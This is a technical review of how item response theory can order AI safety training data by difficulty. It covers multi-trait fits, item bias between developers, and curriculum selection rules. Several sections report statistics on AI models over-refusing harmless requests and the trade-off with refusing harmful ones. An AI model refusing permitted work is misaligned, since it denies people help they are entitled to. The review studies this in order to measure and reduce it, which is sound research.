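Sorting a dataset by difficulty assumes that a model's chance of passing every item depends on the same trait, θ, so that "harder" means the same thing throughout the dataset. But if refusing weapons requests and telling the truth are separate traits, a model can be strong in one and weak in the other, and no single ordering by difficulty holds for every model. The Rasch and two-parameter models both assume one trait, but fitting them gives a difficulty for every item even when that assumption is false, so curriculum builders have to check it separately.

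### How many traits drive the responses

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one scale is enough, using the 134 models that had a valid score for every item in their eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that would reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

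| Trait | Benchmarks that measure it | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity score, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates with both at between −0.67 and −0.77. So the models in this sample that refuse harmful requests most reliably also tend to over-refuse. Strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

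The trait names may be misleading. AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests with little context, and Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, so neither obviously fits the trait the analysis assigned it to. Benchmarks with similar judges appear together in the table, so part of the separation between traits may come from the scoring. This is less of a concern for the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because all the benchmarks in that group use language models as judges.

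Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four traits directly to the individual responses. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The two-trait model had the best Bayesian information criterion. They regard "at least two" traits as the secure conclusion.

Mixing eight benchmarks might be expected to produce several traits, but Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined a single benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used the HarmBench results of 81 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard, with 398 usable items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various IRT models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this on five random splits.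 Their main measure was log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the fitted IRT model gave to the actual response, so lower is better.

| IRT model | Traits | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, traits found by the fit | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Rasch, one trait per kind of item | 3 | 0.263 |
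| Two-parameter, one trait per kind of item | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The two-parameter model's log-loss of 0.470 looks like a fitting failure. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. Yet the published information criteria and parameter counts imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter model and 0.31 for Rasch. A fairer comparison is between the best one-trait model, at 0.322, and the model with three named traits, at 0.258. The geometric mean of the probability given to the true outcome rises from 0.72 with one trait to 0.77 with three. The three-trait model also predicts better when both models use Rasch curves.

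Copyright items seem to account for most of this gap. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. The copyright trait correlates at 0.451 with the direct-request trait, while the direct-request and embedded-request traits correlate at 0.785. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared two-parameter models on new splits, separate traits for direct and embedded requests beat a single trait on all five splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. A curriculum that put both kinds of harmful request on one scale would lose something, but much less than one that also included copyright.

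### Items that are easier for one developer's models

Differential item functioning (DIF) is another sign that a single difficulty scale is incomplete. An item shows DIF if it is easier for one group of models than for another of equal ability. Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three ability bands and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. They then simulated 5,000 response matrices with no group differences, and flagged an item only if its gap exceeded the largest gap in 95% of the simulations.

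Matching models on one overall ability flagged 13 of the 398 items, but matching them separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests left only one flag.

Merging traits into one scale can make an unbiased item appear to favour one developer's models. Suppose one developer's models have ability 1 on copyright items and −1 on direct requests, and another's have the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, all the models have an overall ability of about 0, so they count as equally able. On a copyright item with $b = 0$, the first developer's models pass with probability 0.73 and the second's with 0.27, so the item appears to favour the first developer. Comparing only models with equal copyright ability would remove the apparent bias.

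The drop from 13 to 1 probably overstates how much DIF separate matching removes. At a looser threshold, which about 5% of items, or 20, would exceed by chance, Stewart and colleagues flagged 94 items with overall matching and 50 with separate matching. They also warn that they estimate the separate abilities from the same items they test for DIF, so the matching may absorb real differences between developers.

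For a curriculum, DIF means that the order of difficulty depends on whose models answered the items. A builder who calibrates on one developer's models may get the wrong order for a model from another developer. However, no item met the strict threshold for DIF between closed and open models, even though closed models scored 0.776 on average and open ones 0.507, so a large difference in ability doesn't by itself disturb the order of the items.

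### When values conflict

Copyright and refusal are different traits, but they still correlate positively. The problem is worse when traits correlate negatively, as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless lookalikes can. Suppose that on a scale of strictness, a harmful request has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and a harmless lookalike has $a = -2$ and $b = 0$. A strict model with $\theta = 1$ passes the harmful request with probability 0.88 and the lookalike with probability 0.12. For a lenient model with $\theta = -1$, the probabilities are reversed. Sorting by $b$ would treat the two items as equally hard, but that is true only for a model with $\theta = 0$.

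Total scores hide this conflict. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of item, the strict model and the lenient model each pass half of it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar cancellation when they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. A 25-item adaptive test ranked models much like the full average, with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three measured strictness in the same direction, the correlation rose to 0.96.

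Fits that force $a$ to be positive can badly misplace the lookalikes. If a lookalike has $a = -2$ and $b = 1$, models at $\theta = 0$ pass it with probability 0.88. A positive-only fit will give it a nearly flat slope, say $a = 0.1$, and then needs $b = -20$ to match that probability. Priors would pull $b$ towards zero, but the item would still land near the start of an easy-first order, even if the trainee were very strict and likely to fail it.

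A common cleaning rule would delete such items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats a negative or near-zero correlation between an item and the rest of a test as a sign that the item is problematic. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) derive a similar rule in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability. Given the usual independence assumption, the Rasch model must then hold, and no two items can be negatively correlated. They used violations to flag questions on nine benchmarks, and reviewers found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also looks for items that fit poorly with one dominant trait, but does not examine DIF.

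The rule makes sense for arithmetic, where a better model should do better on every valid question. On mixed safety data, it would treat items that reflect conflicting values as mislabelled. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all their items, the average loading, which gives the strength and direction of an item's relation to the trait, was +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench-Hard supplies about a quarter of the items, so deleting items with negative discrimination could remove most of the examples that teach a model not to over-refuse. The rule would delete whichever group is smaller. In a dataset made up mostly of harmless lookalikes, the fitted trait would be leniency, and the harmful requests would have negative discrimination.

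Builders can avoid this by checking each kind of item separately. In a crowd divided equally between the strict and the lenient model above, responses to a harmful request and a lookalike correlate at −0.58, but responses to two lookalikes correlate at +0.58. Responses to a lookalike therefore correlate positively with responses to other lookalikes only if it is labelled correctly. The check requires knowing each item's kind, and it fails if most labels for items of one kind are wrong.

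The conflict also depends on what the scale measures. Land and Bikel fitted a single ability across 32 subsets that include mathematics, code and general chat, so their θ mostly reflects how well a model judges answers in general. One of their safety subsets mixes correct refusals with over-refusals, and their detector flagged only 4% of it, apparently because stronger models recognise the better response in both cases. Over-refusal items are safe from deletion on this scale, but their difficulties measure how hard it is to recognise the better response rather than to produce it.

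### Difficulty with more than one trait

Over-refusal and harmful compliance don't trade off in every group of models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two failure rates. Some models fit a trade-off. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. But Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both failures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%).

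If the trade-off were as strong among these 21 models as among those Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, the correlation would be around −0.7. The observed correlation is −0.03, with a rough 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.41, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies. They used different models and prompts, and Al Hasan and Biswas compared raw failure rates, many of which were close to zero, instead of fitted abilities.

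A second trait offers one way to reconcile the results. Besides strictness, models may differ in discernment, meaning how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Multidimensional IRT allows for this by giving each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d).$$

Here $\theta_1$ is strictness, $\theta_2$ is discernment, and $d$ sets how easy the item is for a model with both abilities at 0. A harmful request might have $a = (1, 1)$, since both traits help, and a harmless lookalike $a = (-1, 1)$, since strictness hurts. Truong and colleagues show that with several traits the sign of the correlation between two items depends on their discriminations and on how the traits vary across the crowd. In this example, if the traits are independent, the correlation between ability on the two kinds of item is

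$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_2) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_2) + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_1)}.$$

The correlation is 0 when the crowd varies equally in strictness and discernment, and −0.7 when strictness varies about 5.7 times as much. Weak models such as Airavata add variation in discernment. Including them helps with items that every finished model passes, but it may also change whether two values appear to conflict.

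With several traits, an item no longer has one ability level at which the chance of passing is even. The usual summary starts from a model with all abilities at 0 and moves in the direction in which the pass probability rises fastest. After a distance $t$ in that direction the probability is $\sigma(\lVert a\rVert t + d)$, where $\lVert a\rVert = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$. It reaches one half at

$$t = -\frac{d}{\lVert a\rVert},$$

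which is the item's overall difficulty. With one trait and a positive slope this is simply $b$. But each item has its own steepest direction, so two overall difficulties may measure distances along different mixtures of traits. The difficulty along a single trait, with the others held at 0, is $-d/a_1$ or $-d/a_2$, and it can give a different order. Take two items that depend on strictness and truthfulness:

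| Item | $a$ for strictness | $a$ for truthfulness | $d$ | Overall difficulty | Difficulty along strictness | Difficulty along truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Item A comes first in an overall order, but a trainee that becomes more truthful without becoming stricter will reach item B first.

How much this matters depends on how closely the traits are related. Suppose two items each depend on a different trait, have equal slopes, and differ in difficulty by 0.5, and that abilities are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. On a single Rasch scale, every model would find the item with the higher difficulty harder. With two traits, some models find it easier:

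| Traits | Correlation | Models for which the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and embedded requests | 0.785 | 22% |
| Strictness and contextual harm | 0.65 | 28% |
| Direct requests and copyright | 0.451 | 32% |
| Strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 36% |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | about −0.7 | 39% |

These percentages would be smaller for items further apart in difficulty, so a rough division into easy and hard is less affected than an exact ranking. Still, a combined order for refusal and over-refusal is not much better than chance for items half a unit apart.

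### When a middle position is right

Adding traits still leaves the assumption that more of a trait always helps, or always hurts, on a given item. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this assumption suits capabilities but not propensities, their word for tendencies such as risk aversion. One of their examples is a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the sure $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance.

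They replace the single difficulty with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, and multiply two logistic curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - l))\,\sigma(a(u - \theta)).$$

The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1, and narrower bands get steeper slopes. With a base slope of 1 and a band from −1 to 1, a model passes with probability 1.00 at $\theta = 0$, about 0.57 at either limit and 0.07 at −2 or 2. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

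Psychologists and political scientists call such models ideal-point or unfolding models. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) describes how people may disagree with a survey statement because their view lies too far to either side of it. For example, people on both sides of the abortion debate may disagree with a moderate statement about it. *pumBayes* (2025) applies the idea to legislatures, where a centrist bill may lose votes at both extremes.

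An ordinary IRT fit handles such items poorly. If the crowd has equal numbers of models on both sides of the band, the rises and falls cancel and the fitted discrimination is close to zero, so a cleaning rule may delete the item as uninformative. The two limits also don't give items a single order. If item A's band runs from −1 to 1 and item B's from 0 to 3, a trainee moving up from −3 reaches A's band first, but one moving down from 5 reaches B's first. An abliterated model and an over-cautious chat model would therefore need different curricula.

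Preference pairs are simpler because they contain only two responses. In *pumBayes*, the utility of a position falls with its squared distance from the voter's own. Apply this to a pair whose better response lies at $w$ and whose worse response lies at $l$ on a scale of strictness. With logistic noise, a model at $\theta$ prefers the better one with probability

$$\sigma\big((\theta - l)^2 - (\theta - w)^2\big) = \sigma\Big(2(w - l)\Big(\theta - \frac{w + l}{2}\Big)\Big).$$

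This is an ordinary two-parameter curve. Its difficulty is the midpoint between the two responses, and its discrimination is positive if the better response is stricter and negative if it is more lenient. If full compliance is at −1, a careful partial answer at 0 and a flat refusal at 1, then the pair in which the partial answer is better than compliance has $a = 2$ and $b = -0.5$. The pair in which it is better than refusal has $a = -2$ and $b = 0.5$. A strict model at $\theta = 1$ ranks the first pair correctly with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.27.

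A two-parameter fit may be adequate for DPO data if it allows negative slopes and the builder keeps the pairs that have them. Graded prompts in reinforcement learning are more likely to need the two-sided curve, because a response can fail by being too strict or too lenient.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model by using system prompts to push 12 language models towards either extreme of four tendencies. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated θ correlated with the strength of the prompt at 0.9 or above. They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer questions correctly, first from the capabilities each question demands and then from the required tendencies as well. On six existing benchmarks, adding the tendencies raised AUROC (the chance that the classifier ranks a correctly answered question above a failed one) by 0.019 when the benchmark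 was new to the classifier. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. These results are modest evidence that tendencies matter, but they don't test whether two-sided curves predict better than one-sided ones. GPT-4.1 set the limits by applying a written rubric, so they weren't estimated from a crowd's responses.

### Calibration without an answer key

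Someone still has to decide which response passes. A contested moral question may have no agreed answer, and then it is unclear what difficulty would mean. In a model of votes such as *pumBayes*, an issue's parameters only describe where opinion divides, so a bill that splits a legislature evenly isn't harder than one that passes easily.

In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fit IRT to questions that have a correct answer nobody has recorded. They start by treating the majority's answer as correct. They then estimate abilities and item parameters, use these to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeat, so that abler annotators gain influence over the inferred answers. Compared with a fit that used the true answers, the method recovered annotators' abilities reliably on five of six datasets with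 human labels. It was less consistent at recovering item difficulties, which a curriculum needs more than abilities, and it recovered discriminations less well on average. The more complex models had particular trouble estimating difficulty on an image dataset where annotators were right 95% of the time, so they may also struggle with safety items that nearly every model passes.

The data can't fully determine the answer key. Under the Rasch and two-parameter models, reversing the whole key for a yes-or-no dataset and adjusting the parameters to match gives an equally good fit, but the best annotators are now rated the worst. Starting the fitting procedure from the majority vote normally determines which solution it finds. This starting point is sensible when most annotators are right about most items, as with pictures of animals.

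On questions about values, the majority vote decides the outcome, and the procedure can make the majority answer look far more certain than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 models choose answer A, 40 choose answer B, and each model has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the models are independent, the odds in favour of A are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. Models that often side with the minority then get lower ability estimates, which reduces their influence on other items. Wullschleger and colleagues acknowledge that ability estimates can be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views. They compared their results with true answers, but this would not reveal the bias on moral questions, which have no recorded true answers.

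### Separate scales for separate values

Defenders of IRT can reply that items can still be ordered by difficulty within each value. Harmful requests can have one scale, harmless lookalikes another, and questions of truth a third. The results on HarmBench support this, since separate traits for each kind of item predicted held-out responses better than any single trait.

Using three traits instead of one adds few parameters. Stewart and colleagues' two-parameter model with one trait has 877 parameters, and their model with three named traits has 1,039. The 162 additional parameters are two more abilities for each of the 81 models. The number of item parameters stays the same because each item belongs to one scale. A model in which every item depends on all three traits has 2,631 parameters and predicted slightly worse.

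*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how many items separate scales require. The team wrote rubrics for 28 tendencies, including altruism, conformity and need for power, and used GPT-4o to generate 8,376 questions, about 300 per tendency, each meant to depend on only one tendency. At the price that Spagliardi and colleagues paid for multiple-choice responses, having 100 models answer the whole set would cost only about $230.

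Placing each item on the right part of the right scale is harder. Romero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the items and judge which levels of a tendency would lead to the correct choice. On a seven-level scale, its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. Those items were written to measure one tendency, but a question in existing alignment data, such as one about the dangers of a vaccine, may test truthfulness and over-refusal at once. Such items each need several discrimination parameters, which makes the parameter counts large again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' unconstrained fits used up to about 25,000 parameters for the responses of 134 models.

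Scales with fewer items also measure each model's ability less precisely. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of a model's ability estimate is at least 0.43 with the 22 items in HarmBench's smallest harm domain, compared with at least 0.10 with all 398 items. These minimums apply when every item's difficulty matches the model's ability. The number of scales is partly a matter of choice. On HarmBench, dividing the items into seven harm domains predicted responses about as well as dividing them into three kinds of request (0.255 and 0.258, respectively), so it is hard to tell from the responses how finely to divide the data.

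Calibrating each value separately produces several ordered lists, but a trainee needs one sequence of batches, and difficulties on different lists have no common unit. A strictness item and a truthfulness item, each with $b = 0.5$, are both half a standard deviation above the crowd's average on their own traits, but the truthfulness item will be much harder for a trainee that is very strict and not very truthful.

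## Turning item parameters into a training order

Items from separate lists can be compared by the trainee's probability of passing them. For example, if a strictness item and a truthfulness item both have $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a trainee with strictness 1.5 and truthfulness −0.5 passes the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. To use these probabilities, a builder has to estimate the trainee's abilities and then decide which pass probabilities make an item worth training on. Published selection rules conflict on which probabilities those are.

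Four items are enough to show the conflict. The trainee here has $\theta = 0$.

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Pass probability $P$ | $b \le \theta$? | Information $a^2P(1-P)$ | Reward variance $P(1-P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | No | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | No | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Sorting by difficulty gives the order A, B, C, D. Ability matching trains on A and B and holds back C and D. Ranking by information gives C, A, D, B, and ranking by reward variance gives B, A, C, D. So item B comes first by reward variance but last by information, and the most informative item, C, isn't in the ability-matched training set.

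### Sorting by difficulty

The simplest rule takes the list of difficulties and returns the items from lowest $b$ to highest. It needs no responses from the trainee, so a builder can compute the order once and reuse it. It doesn't set the pace, though. Lalor and Yu tested two fixed schedules from earlier work, in which the trainee has access to the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the data at time $t$:

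$$c_{\text{linear}}(t) = \min\Big(1,\; c_0 + (1-c_0)\tfrac{t}{T}\Big), \qquad c_{\text{root}}(t) = \min\Big(1,\; \sqrt{c_0^2 + (1-c_0^2)\tfrac{t}{T}}\Big)$$

Here $c_0$ is the starting fraction and $T$ is the time when all the data become available. Lalor and Yu set $c_0$ to 0.01 and $T$ to half the training run. A quarter of the way through the run, the linear schedule has released about half the data and the root schedule has released 71%.

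The crowd's responses can't rank the items that every model passes or the items that every model fails. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that the items every model fails all get effectively the same top difficulty.

The choice of IRT model for estimating difficulty also matters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* selected benchmark items with parameters from one language and checked how well the selection ranked models in another. Changing from Rasch difficulties to two-parameter difficulties lowered the median rank correlation from 0.877 to 0.795, and adding discrimination to the selection lowered it only slightly more, to 0.777. Estimating discrimination apparently made the difficulty estimates transfer less well between languages. The experiment selected test items rather than training items, but it gives some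 reason to use a Rasch fit when sorting by $b$ alone, provided that reversed labels are rare.

### Matching difficulty to ability

Lalor and Yu's adaptive rule takes the difficulties, the trainee and the labelled data, and repeats three steps in every epoch:

1. Run the trainee on the training items without updating it, and mark each response as a pass or a fail.
2. Hold the difficulties fixed and find the $\theta$ that makes those responses most likely.
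3. Train for one epoch on the items with $b \le \theta$.

Under the Rasch model, step 2 means finding the $\theta$ at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. If the trainee gets worse, $\theta$ falls and the next training set shrinks, which can't happen under the fixed schedules.

*A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (PUDF) addresses two practical problems that arose in scaling up the method. First, a weak trainee may start with so few eligible items that it never improves enough for more to become eligible, so PUDF raises $\theta$ by 0.1 whenever the estimate has failed to improve for two consecutive epochs. Second, estimating $\theta$ on a dataset of about 390,000 examples took hundreds of minutes per epoch, about as long as the training itself, so PUDF estimates it from 1,000 randomly chosen items.

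Both fixes are crude. With 1,000 Rasch items, the standard error of $\theta$ is at least 0.06, and it is about 0.1 if the trainee passes 90% of them. Noise alone could hide a real improvement of 0.1, the size of the step, or produce a false one. The step is also small for an alignment trainee that starts far below the crowd. If each increase takes two epochs, closing a gap of one unit takes 20 epochs, the most PUDF allowed for a whole run.

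Estimating ability on the training items also introduces a bias. PUDF does this so that the validation set doesn't influence training, but the trainee may memorise the items it has seen. Suppose half of the items have $b = -1$, half have $b = 1$, and the trainee starts at $\theta = 0$. If it memorises every easy item and gets no better at the hard ones, its estimated ability rises to about 0.7. The rule then releases harder items because of an improvement that didn't carry over to them.

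### Information and reward variance

Fisher information, $a^2P(1-P)$, measures how precisely a response to an item locates $\theta$. It comes from adaptive testing, where a computer picks each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For the trainee above, 25 items like C would give a standard error of 0.19, compared with 1.0 for 25 items like B.

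Hofmann and colleagues use maximum-information selection to evaluate language models during pretraining. Their method estimates the model's ability, gives the model the unused item with the most information at that ability, and repeats until it has used a set number of items. For a fixed slope $a$, information peaks at $\theta = b$, where it equals $a^2/4$. When they simulated a model improving over 50 checkpoints, the most informative items moved from very easy to very hard. This order resembles an easy-first curriculum, which is presumably why the rule is tempting for training too.

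Item information is sensitive to errors in discrimination because it depends on the squared slope. If item C's true discrimination were 1.25 instead of 2.5, its information would be 0.35 instead of 1.08. Picking the items with the highest information therefore tends to favor those whose discrimination was overestimated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* calls discrimination estimates "especially fragile". *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026), which picks test examples for comparing prompts, uses the Rasch model because it has fewer parameters to estimate from limited data.

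With the Rasch model, $a = 1$ for every item and information equals $P(1-P)$. That is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, a quantity with a direct role in some kinds of reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the trainee answers each prompt several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the prompt contributes no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the update from that prompt is

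$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the passing and failing answers. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight answers it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single pass and 0 for a unanimous group.

A prompt with pass probability $p$ gives a unanimous group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that a group of eight has a 0.992 chance of being mixed at $p = 0.5$ and a 0.337 chance at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 37,970 mathematics prompts eight times each, and 51.4% of the prompts were wasted because they gave unanimous groups.

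Reward variance is therefore the best-founded of these rules for GRPO, but it can't be read directly from a crowd of models' results. The $P$ in an item characteristic curve is the share of models at a given ability that pass, while the $p$ in GRPO is the share of one trainee's own attempts that pass. Suppose half of the models at $\theta = 0$ always pass an item and the other half always fail it. Then $P = 0.5$ and $P(1-P)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25, yet no trainee from this group would produce a mix of passes and failures. Item B may have this problem. Its slope is so low that $P$ only rises from 0.31 at $\theta = -2$ to 0.69 at $\theta = 2$, which means that something other than ability decides who passes. It could be a second trait, a noisy judge or a bad label. A few attempts by the trainee itself would show whether its own results vary.

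The argument also doesn't extend to supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which have no groups to compare. In both, an example that the trainee always gets wrong still produces a gradient, and DPO gives such pairs extra weight. Yang and colleagues nevertheless use $P(1-P)$ to select supervised data, reasoning that a model learns most from items it is neither sure to pass nor sure to fail. On Llama 3 8B, the subsets chosen this way beat random subsets by between 0.1 and 4.6 points across three datasets and four subset sizes. This gives some support for choosing items of intermediate difficulty, although they estimated difficulty from one model's loss.

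In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) are more sceptical of per-item scores in general. They used each of five difficulty scores to select the hardest examples for fine-tuning, and random selection often worked as well or better. They attribute this to coverage. When they clustered the examples, accuracy tended to be lower the more a subset's mix of clusters differed from that of the full data (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Selecting by information or reward variance could have the same flaw if the top-ranked items resemble one another. A curriculum that eventually uses all the data has this problem only in its early stages, and a builder can reduce it by ranking items within each cluster and taking some from every cluster.

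### Measuring a model and teaching it

An item can measure a model's ability well without being useful for training it. For example, a vocabulary question can be an excellent measure of a student's reading ability, but learning that one word barely improves the student's reading. A curriculum builder needs to know how much training on an item changes $\theta$, but Fisher information describes only how much information a response provides about a fixed $\theta$.

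There is an idealised case in which discrimination does predict learning. Imagine a trainee whose only adjustable parameter is $\theta$. Supervised training raises the log-probability of a pass, and plain reinforcement learning raises the pass probability itself. The slopes that the two methods climb are

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log P = a(1-P), \qquad \frac{dP}{d\theta} = aP(1-P).$$

| Item | Supervised slope $a(1-P)$ | Reinforcement learning slope $aP(1-P)$ |
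|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.94 | 0.43 |
| D | 1.36 | 0.13 |

Item C comes first and B last in both columns, so this imaginary trainee learns more from steep items. But discrimination enters only to the first power here, whereas Fisher information squares it. Supervised training also ranks D, which the trainee almost always fails, above A, which it usually passes. So Fisher information isn't quite the right formula, even in the case most favourable to discrimination.

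A real trainee has billions of weights, so it can learn to pass item C by changing only how it responds to that wording. Discrimination would predict learning only if training on a steep item improved the trainee's responses to other items on the same scale more than training on a shallow item did. The models in the crowd would also have to differ for reasons that training can change. If stronger models pass an item mainly because they are larger, we can infer little from its slope about what a small trainee can learn from it.

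The most solid argument for putting the most discriminating items first is that low discrimination often signals a defective item. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests on a general-knowledge benchmark, sets of 100 questions selected for information contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. Avoiding bad labels should help training as much as testing. But a builder can get this benefit by sending the least discriminating items for review, without putting the most discriminating ones first.

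One reason not to order training by discrimination is that it depends partly on the population taking the test. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a study of 793 reading-comprehension questions, separates the questions by exam level for this reason. If the judge for a safety item checks for set phrases such as "I cannot", the item may sharply separate models by their wording, and training on it might teach little beyond the phrase. Discrimination can also undervalue an item that every finished chat model passes. The item doesn't distinguish between those models, but it may be exactly what a model being trained after its guardrails were removed needs to learn.

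One could test the link directly by training copies of the same model on items with equal pass probabilities but different slopes, then comparing the copies' gains on held-out items from the same scale. The closest existing experiment uses items with effectively infinite slopes.

### Transitional problems

*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) grades problems by which models in a series pass them, without fitting curves. The models $M_0, M_1, \dots, M_n$ are listed in order of increasing strength. A problem is transitional at level $k$ if $M_k$ and every stronger model pass it and every weaker model fails it. The procedure discards all other problems. To train the model at level $i$, the LevelUp order presents the problems from level $i+1$, then $i+2$, and so on to $n$, with equal training effort at each level. LevelDown reverses this order, and a third condition shuffles the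 same problems.

In IRT terms, a transitional problem behaves like an item with unlimited discrimination and a difficulty between the abilities of $M_{k-1}$ and $M_k$. But with a short series, an ordinary item can look like one. Suppose six models are spaced one unit apart, from $\theta = -2.5$ to $\theta = 2.5$, and an item has $b = 0$. It shows a clean transition at some level 95% of the time if $a = 3$, but still 55% of the time if $a = 1$ and 24% of the time if $a = 0.4$. A longer series would reject more items with low discrimination, but also more with high discrimination, because a single unlucky failure by a strong model disqualifies a problem.

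The series can be models of several sizes from one family, one model given different numbers of worked examples, or checkpoints saved during training. In one experiment, Inamdar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, kept six checkpoints with accuracies from 35% to 59%, and used them to order the data for a fresh copy of the same model. This largely removes the mismatch between the models used to measure difficulty and the model being trained, but it requires an extra training run.

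The chess experiments are the most relevant to teaching. Training on problems from the level just above a model's own was almost always the best way to improve it on new problems from that level. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the training and test problems were presumably similar. Transitional problems also worked better than ordinary training data, even in random order. Problems that sharply separate models may therefore be useful for training.

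On safety data, the method would depend entirely on the definition of strength. If a stronger model is one that refuses more harmful requests, a harmless request that looks harmful does not count as a transitional problem when only the lenient models answer it. A ban on items with negative discrimination would exclude such requests in much the same way.

### Negative slopes and separate competences

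Ability matching fails differently when slopes are negative. The condition $b \le \theta$ guarantees a pass probability of at least one half when $a > 0$, but at most one half when $a < 0$. A trainee at $\theta = 0$ has a 0.12 probability of passing a lookalike with $a = -2$ and $b = -1$, yet the rule admits that item. If $b = 1$ instead, the probability is 0.88, yet the rule holds the item back. Maximum information has a related problem. Squaring $a$ removes its sign, so a pair with a reversed label scores exactly as high as the same pair labelled correctly.

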